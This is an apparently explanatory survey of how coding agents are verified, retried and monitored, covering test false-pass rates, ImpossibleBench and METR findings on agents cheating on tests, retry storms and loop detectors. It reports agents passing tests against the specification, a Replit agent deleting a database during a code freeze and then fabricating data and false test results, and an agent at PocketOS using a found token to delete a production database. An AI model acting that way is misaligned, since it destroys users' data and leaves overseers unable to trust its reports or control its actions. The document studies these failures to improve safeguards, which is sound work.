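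Iyengar repeated the measurement across 17 models on HumanEval and found that the chance that a wrong program passed rose with the model's ability, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. This pattern looks opposite to the earlier one because the two findings concern different quantities. A strong model writes few wrong programs, so few of its accepted programs are wrong, but its wrong programs are more likely to pass, probably because they are nearly right. A developer who switches to a better model therefore has to measure *f* again.

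A second verifier helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two verifiers each passed 5 percent of wrong answers and erred independently, only 0.25 percent would pass both, and the share of accepted answers that are right on the hard task would rise from 29 to 89 percent. If both made the same mistakes, it would stay at 29 percent. Real verifiers fall between these two cases. Iyengar examined eight language models acting as judges of mathematics answers and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the success rate by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges shared fewer mistakes, and the same change raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points.

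Using a verifier can also be worse than using none. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent fixed 32.5 percent of the bugs with a single attempt at each. When a model judged each patch and the harness submitted only those the model accepted, the figure fell to 25.1 percent, because the model rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people. Coding agents often have to write their own, and these can share the errors of the code they check. The agent repairing `mean` treated an empty list as `None`. If it writes a test based on the same mistake, the test will call `mean(None)` and expect 0, and the faulty edit will pass.

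Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, add that this can happen without any attempt to cheat, since an agent that misreads the specification writes code and tests that share the mistake. Even an agent that has read the specification correctly tests only the cases it thought of. Sion and April had agents build software services, then planted 46 faults to see which tests would catch them. Tests written by a model in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or tests, caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, though they occasionally had a wrong expected result. In this small study, using a model from a different company did not improve detection further.

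The *FeatureArc* experiment shows how weak self-written tests can be. The agents finished 73.8 percent of stages with their last test passing, but only 52.7 percent of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4 percent of all stages. Even Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, succeeded on 68.6 percent of stages when its own last test passed and 68.1 percent when that test failed.

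Wang and colleagues report that passing self-tests were least reliable after a failed stage. The false-pass formula explains most of this.

| Previous stage | All stages that passed the hidden tests | Stages with a passing self-test that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In both rows, a passing self-test raises the chance that the work is right by less than two percentage points. These figures imply that a wrong stage ended with a passing self-test at least 90% as often as a right one. More wrong work passed after a failure mainly because there was more of it, and the tests were not much worse at distinguishing right work from wrong.

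Covering every requirement helped only a little. Stages whose checks covered all the requirements passed the hidden tests 54.9 percent of the time, compared with 42.1 percent for stages whose checks covered only some. A test can target the right behaviour and still expect the wrong result. Unfair hidden tests probably don't explain the gap, because Wang and colleagues inspected 60 of the conflicts and traced every expected result to the specifications or the existing code.

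Agents also tended to disregard failures in their own tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent attributed the failure to an unrelated or pre-existing problem. It had checked this against the original code in only 23 cases.

### When the tests contradict the task

The formula treats *f* as fixed. This suits resampling, where a wrong answer passes by accident. But an agent that reads the test results can fit its work to the tests, so *f* may rise from one attempt to the next.

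*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents cheat to pass tests. It took tasks from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, and changed the tests to conflict with the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests require incompatible results. The prompt told the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An honest solution can't pass these tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

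On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and o3 49 percent. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are self-contained programming problems. Newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and GPT-4.1 rarely cheated.

Passing the faulty test proves that the code violates the specification, but not that the model meant to deceive anyone. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified the behaviour the test required as backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task.

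Allowing several submissions with feedback on the failed tests raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent, but it also raised the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80 to 83 percent. At these rates, if 5 tasks in 100 had contradictory tests, retrying would add nearly three genuine passes and 0.25 false ones. The tradeoff looks much worse for an agent that often works with faulty tests. Cheating was also more common on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of harder ones, so models don't cheat only as a last resort on work they find hard.

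### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

Agents also cheat on tasks that have an honest solution. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task rules out.

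| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The highest is more than twenty times as long. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the suspect runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and counting those runs as failures assumes the model could not have solved the tasks honestly.

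METR also thinks the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had a right to review the post, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges cheating in its own documentation for the model.

### Better tests and permission to stop

One reply is that these faults lie in the tests and instructions, which developers can fix. On the hard task from earlier, lowering *f* from 5 to 1 percent would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 29 to 67 percent.

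Developers can lower *f* by looking for wrong answers that have passed. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a system that searches for inputs likely to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. One such input exposed a faulty program that had passed a benchmark's tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) turns such inputs into permanent tests for a collection of bug-fixing tasks. Models first review the patches and label those they consider false passes. A new test is kept only if the official fix and every patch without that label pass it. This guards against tests that reject correct work, and it left 493 new tests on 143 tasks. The labels are imperfect, though. When two of the researchers checked 15 patches labelled as false passes, one judged 10 of the patches wrong and the other judged 12 wrong.

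A finite set of tests is unlikely to bring *f* to zero for ordinary software. A formal proof checker comes closest, which is why Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers highest among feedback signals and a model's assessment of itself lowest. But few everyday tasks come with the formal definition of correctness that a checker needs.

There is stronger evidence, at least for some models, that letting agents stop reduces cheating. The standard *ImpossibleBench* prompt already included an instruction to stop if a test was flawed, but the harness kept the run going. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on the original tasks dropped slightly.

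The prompt's wording also affects how often models cheat. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in up to 92 percent of cases under looser prompts and 1 percent under the strictest. The strictest prompt lowered o3's rate from over 85 percent to 33 percent. Loosening the prompt had less effect on the SWE-bench tasks, where it raised GPT-5's rate from 54 to 66 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55 percent.

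Hiding the tests from agents cut cheating to almost nothing but also lowered honest performance, since agents lost useful feedback. Making the tests read-only preserved that performance and worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, but other shortcuts remained open. Another model monitoring for cheating caught 86 to 89 percent of cases on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

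All these results come from 2025 models, on tasks that contained a contradiction the agent could find. An agent can report a problem only if it notices one, and the agents in *FeatureArc* seldom did. Allowing agents to report that a task is impossible would also help less on tasks like METR's, where an honest solution exists and an agent that doesn't cheat has to keep working or admit that it has failed.

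## When does retrying cause harm in a live system?

Most of the agents described so far worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer or simulated service that the researchers could discard after each run. A failed attempt there uses some computing time, and if the agent deletes the wrong file, the next run starts with a new copy. In a live system, a failed attempt can make a payment, email a customer, delete a database or cause a burst of traffic that slows the service for everyone else, and removing the attempt from the transcript doesn't undo any of these.

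Retry procedures that work well in a sandbox can do damage in a live system. A harness can sample a program five times and keep one that passes, but sampling a refund five times could send five refunds. A clean restart may also delete the model's only record that a refund has already gone out.

Expected damage can outweigh the other costs of an attempt. In the earlier stopping example, where the task was worth $4, a $0.50 attempt was worth making if its chance of success was above 12.5 percent. A 2 percent risk of $100 in damage adds $2 to the expected cost of each attempt, which raises that threshold to 62.5 percent. The first attempt has a 60 percent chance of success, so it is no longer worth making.

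### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for $400. (The example is invented.)

1. The model requests `pay(supplier='Acme', amount=400)`, and the harness passes the request to a payment service.
2. The service transfers the money.
3. The network loses the confirmation. After 30 seconds the harness stops waiting and appends a timeout error to the transcript.
4. The model requests the payment again, and the service transfers another $400.

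An agent gets the same timeout error whether a payment went through or the network lost the request before it reached the service, and retrying is correct only in the second case. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 payments time out, ten of them after the money has moved. An agent that retries all 20 pays ten suppliers twice, but if it retries none, the other ten go unpaid.

An action is idempotent if it has the same effect whether the agent carries it out once or several times. Marking an invoice as approved is idempotent, but paying it is not. Small differences in a request can change whether it is idempotent. "Delete the backup from 3 March" is idempotent because there is nothing left to delete the second time, whereas "delete the oldest backup" removes another backup each time.

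Idempotent actions are safe to repeat, but the first one can still do harm. Deleting the only copy of a database is perfectly idempotent.

### Idempotency keys and reworded requests

Engineers make payments safe to repeat by attaching an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same across retries. The payment service stores the key with the result of the first request. If a second request arrives with that key, the service returns the stored result without moving any money. In the example, the agent's second request would have fetched the confirmation that the network lost.

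An ordinary program stores its request and resends it unchanged, including the idempotency key. In an agent, the model writes a new request for each retry. After an error, it may change the description from "March invoice" to "Invoice 1042 (March)", split the payment in two or switch to another payment tool. A service that finds duplicates by comparing the contents of requests would treat each of these as a new payment. An idempotency key won't prevent duplicates if the harness generates a new one for every tool call or leaves the model to make one up.

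The harness can avoid this by deriving the key from the job. If it uses the supplier's invoice number, every attempt to pay invoice 1042 carries the same key, however the model words the request. Two separate invoices for $400 still get different keys. The developer has to decide in advance what counts as the same job, which is easy for invoices but harder for emails, since a second message could be a duplicate or a necessary correction.

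If a service doesn't support keys, the agent can look up the supplier's recent payments before trying again. This checks the outcome in the environment instead of relying on the error in the transcript. The lookup is less reliable than a key because a slow payment may not appear in the records yet.

Retrying can also duplicate actions other than payments. DZone, a website for software developers, gives the example of a program that submits a job to a queue. The queue stores the job until a machine is free to run it, so submitting it again just creates a duplicate.

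### How retries multiply

A flood of retries can harm more people than a duplicate payment does, because it can bring down a service that many people use. When failures are independent, a single retry raises the success rate of a service that works 99 percent of the time to 99.99 percent, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems*. But failures during an outage are not independent, and each retry adds to the load.

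Suppose a service can normally handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 900. A fault cuts its capacity to 800, so 100 requests fail in the first second. If clients immediately retry every failed request, 1,000 requests arrive in the next second and 200 fail, then 1,100 arrive and 300 fail. In the tenth second, 1,000 requests fail. If the fault then disappears, the service still needs about ten more seconds to clear the backlog. Real services can do worse because refusing a request also uses some capacity.

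*Addressing Cascading Failures*, from Google's book on running large services, defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback. For example, when one overloaded copy of a service fails, its traffic moves to the remaining copies and makes them more likely to fail too. The book's appendix *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* warns that retries can turn a low error rate into enough traffic to start such a cascade.

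The number of calls grows even faster when a request passes through several programs that each retry. If three layers make up to four attempts each, one request at the top can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls at the bottom. The engineering notes of awesome-everything credit this example to Google's book. A DZone article describes a platform where one request could become 27. Each team had chosen a reasonable retry count for its own layer, but nobody had worked out the total.

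An agent adds another layer of retries. If the model also makes four attempts, the 64 calls become 256, and an agent may try far more than four times. The transcript may contain only one error for 64 failed calls, so the model can't take the hidden calls into account. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) therefore recommends a single limit of two or three retries per operation across all layers, including the agent. If the library that sends the request uses all of those retries, the agent should not retry the operation.

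The blog also describes agents that harm only their own user. An agent reaches a usage limit and retries, hitting the same limit each time, until the failed retries use up the user's whole allowance.

### Which safeguards work for agents?

Engineers have several standard ways to control retries. How well each one works for an agent depends mostly on whether it needs to recognise that two requests are the same.

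| Safeguard | How it works | Use with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential backoff | The client waits longer after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds | Works if the harness enforces the wait, though the model may try another tool in the meantime |
| Jitter | The client adds a random amount to each wait, so that many clients don't return at the same moment | Works unchanged, and matters most when many agents share a service |
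| Retry budget | The system caps the total number of retries, for example at 10 percent of requests | Misses reworded requests, which look new, unless the cap covers all calls |
| Circuit breaker | The client stops calling a service after too many failures, then tests it later with a few requests | Works whatever the wording, but the agent may reach the same system by another route |
| Idempotency key | The service recognises a repeat of the same job and returns the earlier result | Works if the harness ties the key to the job |

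These safeguards all deal with requests that fail or repeat. They do nothing about a single destructive request that succeeds.

### A loop that cost $50,000

One case in which repetition did cause the harm comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security consultants. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent got into a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to other software services) in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

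In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) adds details that he attributes to the same report. The agent had to reconcile irregularities in a financial-services company's ledger. It found a corrupted null value, a field with no usable content, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction. Churchill's account is second-hand, and his company runs its own agents.

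If Churchill's account is right, this was a persistent fault, so repeating the same formatting step could not have worked. Backoff would have slowed the spending, but an idempotency key might not have reduced it, because a service can charge for a call that changes nothing.

The agent made more than four calls per second at an average of about $3.30 each, spending over $800 a minute. If a person had taken ten minutes to respond to an alert, the agent would have spent another $8,000 in that time. Churchill argues that the harness should check a spending limit before each paid call, because dashboards and alerts report money already spent.

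Limits on single requests may not catch this kind of run, because each request can stay within its limit while the total cost keeps rising. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an estimate from OWASP, which publishes security guidance, that the cost of each turn can rise from a tenth of a cent to about 50 cents by turn 100 as the transcript grows.

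The agent also had direct write access to the billing databases. Churchill points out that an agent that could only propose corrections would still have wasted money but could not have changed live records. Repetition explains the size of the bill, but the disruption also depended on the access the company had given the agent.

### One harmful fix at PocketOS

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, with a single request. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post quoted in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to "fix" it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the database, and deleting it also deleted the backups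 stored with it.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that one API call deleted PocketOS's database and that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. Crane wrote at first that the company had lost new customer sign-ups and three months of reservations. Both this article and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* report that PocketOS eventually got its data back, so the lasting harm was much smaller than first reported.

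The public account of why the agent did this is weak evidence. It comes from Crane and from the agent, which Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The Verge warns readers to treat those parts with caution. A model explaining an earlier action generates a plausible account from the text in its context, and has no separate record of what caused its choice. The deletion and the outage are much better established than their cause.

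The damage here came from the agent trying a different action after the credential error, an approach that often helps in coding tasks. The Verge reports that the agent used an access token it had found, and that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed deletion. Repeating the failed action would have been harmless, since the agent would probably have received the same error until someone stopped it. An ordinary program with a retry rule would not have looked for another token.

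Railway carried out the request successfully, so safeguards that count errors or look for repeated calls would not have reacted. Crane complained that Railway's system had no confirmation step, such as typing "DELETE", but an agent could easily type the word itself. Approval has to come from a person or from software outside the agent's control, and backups have to require credentials that the agent doesn't have.

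*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes a similar case at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. An internal agent troubleshooting a problem deleted and recreated part of a live environment, which caused an outage of about 13 hours.

### Replit and broken instructions

Another well-known deletion happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform for building software. According to WitnessAI, a security company, a coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The agent used one destructive command, so it was not in a retry loop. The case resembles the one at PocketOS, but WitnessAI does not mention an error that the agent was trying to fix, so the deletion may not have been a second attempt.

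The agent then made the damage worse. It produced fake data and false test results, and it delayed the recovery by wrongly claiming that a rollback (restoring the earlier version of the database) was impossible. Zhao and colleagues found similar fabricated evidence in some terminal runs.

The Replit agent made changes despite explicit instructions not to. Halamish and Tokarev report that the PocketOS agent also overrode explicit safety instructions. Persistence helps an agent get past obstacles on a long task, but it can also lead the agent to override an instruction that blocks its progress. Withholding the permissions needed for a forbidden action prevents the agent from taking it, which an instruction in the prompt only makes less likely.

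These cases can't show how often agents disregard such instructions, because the news doesn't cover agents that obey a code freeze by stopping after an error. The cheating rates from *ImpossibleBench* come closer to measuring this, but its tasks were designed to tempt agents to cheat and had no effect on live systems.

### How often does this happen?

Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security company Cyera, have the largest collection of incidents among these sources. From 7,246 public reports between September 2023 and May 2026, they verified 344 incidents relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm without any attacker. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports, then reviewed the results by hand.

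Deletion was the most common kind of damage, accounting for 65 of the 137 incidents that involved system damage, financial loss or unauthorised action by an agent. Almost all the deletions involved a coding agent that could run destructive commands without confirmation. Runaway bills fall under financial harm, which accounts for 19 incidents in the text but 10 in the accompanying chart. The main categories also add up to 218 incidents instead of 188, so either some incidents were counted twice or the figures contain a mistake.

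On these numbers, deletions are at least three times as common as all financial losses, including those from trading and from loops. But a deleted database is more likely to become public than a large invoice, which a company can pay quietly. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours dramatic cases. They also do not count loops separately, and loops caused some of the service outages they list.

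Only 27 cases were reported in the first eleven months of 2025, but reports rose sharply from December. Halamish and Tokarev attribute the rise to companies letting agents work unattended. This is plausible, but the number of agents in use and the press's interest in them may also have grown. Without knowing the number of runs, we can't tell from these reports whether the risk per run rose.

Surveys can reveal problems that never became public. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) reports that 97 percent of surveyed organisations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity. In 36 percent, a runaway session had a material effect on the budget or operations. Only 32 percent had software that stops an agent stuck repeating itself.

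The 97 percent figure means little by itself, because it would include a company that had one slightly expensive session in a million. The 36 percent figure is more worrying, although it depends on what each respondent considered material. Cognizant, a consultancy, has an interest in selling help with such problems, and its definition of a runaway session also covers agents that collect more data than they need.

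Nanda and colleagues' figure of about 5 percent at Meta is a rate per run that counts all loops, including harmless ones. To calculate a rate of harm from it, an operator would also need to know how often a loop involves an action with lasting effects and how often a safeguard stops it.

Even if only a small share of loops caused lasting damage, it could matter at scale. If 5 percent of runs looped and one loop in 1,000 caused lasting damage (an invented figure), a company with 10,000 runs a day would average one incident every two days. An operator could estimate this share from its own logs by checking which repeated calls had changed something outside the transcript. It would have to count harmful fixes separately, because they may contain no repeated calls.

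## What gets an agent out of a loop?

The simplest protection against a loop is a limit on the number of steps. A limit of 100 calls would have capped the accounting agent's $50,000 bill at about $330, since each call cost about $3.30.

### Step limits

Most frameworks for building agents include a limit on the number of steps an agent can take. LangChain's setting is `max_iterations`, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds `max_turns`. A limit ends a loop without completing the task, and it works only if it covers the whole loop. If a developer allows an agent ten turns per call, but an outer program calls the agent again whenever a checker rejects its answer, the loop can continue indefinitely.

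In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 public agent projects for loops of this kind. Their tool reads a project's source code without running it and builds a graph of the model calls, tool calls and continuation checks, including connections that exist only through a framework's settings. It then looks for cycles that can repeat a costly action or keep adding to the transcript, and checks whether a limit applies to the whole cycle.

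The search produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. The most common kinds were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14). In an assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returned an empty output, the program added "Respond with a real output" to the transcript and called the model again. Nothing in the code would have stopped this if the output had stayed empty.

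Only 0.7 percent of the projects had a confirmed loop, but this is probably an undercount. The tool handles only Python code written with one of eight frameworks, and Hou and colleagues found seven more cases among those flagged by two other methods. The study shows only that the code permits an endless loop, not that one has ever occurred.

### Detecting repeated calls

A loop detector can act before the agent reaches its limit. The simplest kind stores the name and arguments of each tool call and reacts to, say, three identical calls in a row. It misses alternating calls and new commands based on the same wrong diagnosis. It also flags harmless test reruns unless it tracks file changes.

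Evidence from bug-fixing agents suggests that simple signals predict failure only weakly. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared three monitors on runs by Qwen3.6-27B, each set to interrupt about 5 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. A monitor that only counted steps caught 19.8 percent of the failing runs. AgentStop, an existing method that uses repeated steps, token counts and the model's token probabilities, caught 21.0 percent. A small language model trained to predict failure from the bug report and the latest eight steps caught 30.5 percent.

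After a detector finds a loop, the harness still has to get the agent out of it. Banning the repeated call made Gumaan's small agent repeat itself less, but it did not help the agent solve more tasks.

### Guidance during the run

Wink, which Nanda and colleagues built at Meta, tries to redirect the agent instead. A second language model, the observer, reads the transcript at fixed intervals, such as every five steps, and checks for loops, repeated tool errors and departures from the user's instructions. If it finds one, it writes brief advice, which the harness inserts into the transcript. For example, an agent that keeps reading an unchanged file may get a reminder that the contents are already in its history. The user doesn't see the advice, and the agent keeps working while the observer reads.

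In a sample of about 42,800 runs from before the intervention, the classifiers detected loops in 5.21 percent and at least one kind of misbehaviour in 29.2 percent. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but looped more often, in 3.59 percent of runs compared with 2.18 percent. Developers may have given Opus harder work, which could explain some of the difference.

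Nanda and colleagues measured recovery in 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened. They had a language model read up to 15 steps after the intervention. An agent counted as recovered if it made clear progress and did not repeat the misbehaviour. The table gives the percentage that recovered.

| Misbehaviour | Runs with one intervention | Runs with several |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems, mainly loops | 94.3 | 73.8 |
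| Repeated tool errors | 91.6 | 87.9 |
| Departures from instructions | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| All | 90.9 | 79.1 |

An agent that recovered from a loop may still have failed its task, for example by writing the wrong code afterward, and the judge had no test of the final result. The judge also made mistakes. In a manual check of a few dozen runs, about 86 percent of those it marked as recovered had actually recovered.

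The 91 percent figure is also high partly because of how the runs were grouped. An agent that keeps misbehaving is likely to get a second intervention, which moves it out of the first group. Combining the two groups gives a recovery rate of about 85 percent. Some of these agents would have recovered without help, and Nanda and colleagues saw cases where an agent recovered before the advice arrived.

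A comparison with untreated runs shows a smaller effect. In one experiment, the observer checked two sets of runs, but the harness inserted the observer's advice into only one set. The observer found misbehaviour in 18.6 percent of its checks without advice and 15.1 percent with it.

The strongest evidence comes from a 15-day trial with Wink switched on for half of the live traffic. Tokens per session fell by 5.3 percent, and the number of times engineers had to step in fell by 4.2 percent. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29 to 5.07 percent. Running time also fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

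These effects are averages over all sessions, including the majority in which the agent did nothing wrong. If the whole token saving came from the 29 percent of sessions in which the agent misbehaved, and those sessions were of average length, the saving in them would be about 18 percent. None of these measures shows whether the agents completed more tasks, since an agent that gives up early also uses fewer tokens.

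In a sample of runs that did not recover after receiving advice, the agent ignored the advice in 37 percent and stopped too early in 22 percent. Another 19 percent failed because of broken tools, which advice to the agent could not have fixed.

### Scoring each step

Some systems use a process reward model to evaluate every stage of a run, instead of only the final result, whether or not the agent is visibly stuck. SWE-PRM (Gandhi et al., 2025) applies this to coding agents. A stronger model checks the run against a list of common inefficiencies, such as redundant searching, loops and failing to stop when finished, and adds written feedback to the agent's prompt.

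Wang and colleagues tested SWE-PRM with Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluator on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs per bug.

| Agent's model | Bugs fixed without feedback | Bugs fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% |

With feedback from SWE-PRM, the weakest agent gained 4.2 points and the strongest lost 3.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model benefits from a stronger model's advice, while the same advice interrupts a capable model that is already reasoning well. Three models are too few to establish this, and they were testing SWE-PRM as a rival to their own method. But the loss is a reason to test such feedback on each new model, because advice given throughout a run can also disturb runs that would have succeeded.

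### Rerunning from the step that went wrong

Advice added late in a run leaves the earlier mistake in place. A more drastic remedy is to find the step that caused the failure, return the agent to that point, tell it what went wrong and let it continue.

*AgentDebug*, a method by Zhu and colleagues, finds the root cause of a failed run and gives the agent feedback on it. Across household tasks, online shopping and general research questions, this feedback raised task success by a relative 26 percent, which would take an agent from solving 40 percent of its tasks to about 50 percent. *AgentDebugX*, a later toolkit, fixed 13 of 73 failed research questions in a single rerun, raising overall accuracy from 55.8 to 63.6 percent. Three other self-correction methods fixed 4 to 6. The gain depends on knowing which answers were wrong, because rerunning correct ones could have made some of them wrong.

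Diagnosing a failure is worthwhile only if it leads to better repairs than arbitrary corrections do. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested this with groups of agents that work together. GPT-4o wrote a correction for the step that the method identified as the cause of failure, and the agents continued from there. Their success rate rose from 15.4 to 37.8 percent, while random repairs raised it only to 18.3 percent.

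*Repair or Resample?* (2026), which also studied groups of agents, found less benefit from diagnosis. Running the whole task again without any feedback worked best for every group it tested, and two methods that added feedback gave no advantage with the same number of attempts. But one rerun counted as successful even though the agents lacked the evidence to work out the rate the question asked for. With either feedback method, the agents reported that they could not determine the rate. In the rerun without feedback, they gave the accepted answer, 30 percent, but said they were relying on general historical patterns.

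One reason for the mixed results may be that the step a judge blames is often not the one that did the damage. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this by restarting failed runs from many of their own intermediate steps. They define the value of a point in a run as

*V*(*t*) = the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from step *t* with its remaining steps

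If *V* is 0.5 after step 8 and 0.1 after step 9, the agent lost most of its chance of success at step 9. To estimate *V* after a step, the researchers restored the files and transcript to that point, let the agent continue many times, and ran the official tests on each result. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

The researchers did this for 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, then asked four OpenAI models to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. At 64 of the 95 labelled steps they tested, the chance of success did not fall at all. Restarting the agent just before such a step would therefore not help by itself, though advice about the mistake might.

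The largest drop usually came early, about 28 percent of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. The action at that point was often harmless, such as reading a file, but it was when the agent adopted a wrong explanation of the bug. The judges tended to blame the later edit that implemented this explanation. In 30 runs, no single step accounted for at least half of the loss, so no one step could be well described as the first mistake.

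### When to start again

If nobody can reliably locate the mistake, the harness can abandon the run and start afresh. It then gives up whatever chance the current run still had, and the new run has only the remaining steps to work with. Let *R*(*b*) be the chance that a fresh run succeeds within *b* steps. With a total budget of *B* steps, restarting after step *t* is better when

*R*(*B* − *t*) > *V*(*t*)

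Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 steps. At step 30, it may have a 10 percent chance of success if it continues and a 45 percent chance if it starts over with the remaining 70 steps, so it should restart. At step 90, a fresh run might have almost no chance of finishing in the ten steps left, so continuing may be better even if the current run is going badly.

Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the first point where a fresh run had a clear advantage would raise success from 44 to 57 percent. The calculation covers only tasks the agent sometimes solved, about one in seven of those tested. It also assumes that the harness never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, so 57 percent is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. When they tested actual restarts at these points, the agent succeeded in 39 percent of 240 runs, compared with an estimated 26 percent if it had continued.

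An early restart helps only if the harness can identify which runs need it. Restarting at the step a judge had identified as the mistake lowered success by 3 to 8 points. The two older judges tended to pick later steps and sometimes found no mistake in a failed run. The two newest found "mistakes" in eight of ten successful runs, which the harness would then have restarted. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered success by 7 points, even though the useful restarts came at step 7 on average.

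### Why an accurate monitor can be worthless

A monitor that predicts failure might seem to solve this problem. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam show why accurate predictions are not enough. Let *q* be the chance that the current run succeeds if left alone and *p* the chance that a fresh run succeeds with the remaining budget. If the monitor flags a share τ of the failing runs and a share φ of the successful ones, restarting the flagged runs changes the success rate by

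gain = (1 − *q*)τ*p* − *q*φ(1 − *p*)

The first term counts failures that a restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that a restart turns into failures. If half of 1,000 runs would succeed without interruption, and a monitor correctly classifies 90 percent of each half, it interrupts 450 runs that would have failed and 50 that would have succeeded.

| Chance that a fresh run succeeds | Failures recovered | Successes lost | Change in success rate |
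|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | −5 points |
| 10% | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 50% | 225 | 25 | +20 points |
| 80% | 360 | 10 | +35 points |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. If the agent can't do the task, even a perfect monitor adds no successes, though stopping early would still save money.

Jain and Vedam also collected 194 runs on 19 bugs in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. From the recorded runs, they calculated the effect of restarting every unfinished attempt after 16 model calls, with a total limit of 30 calls. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which usually finished early, the success rate rose from 82.9 to 85.1 percent on the first seven bugs. The whole gain came from one failed attempt at one bug, and it disappeared when they added new bugs. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often needed more than 16 calls, the same rule lowered the success rate from 68.6 to 26.3 percent.

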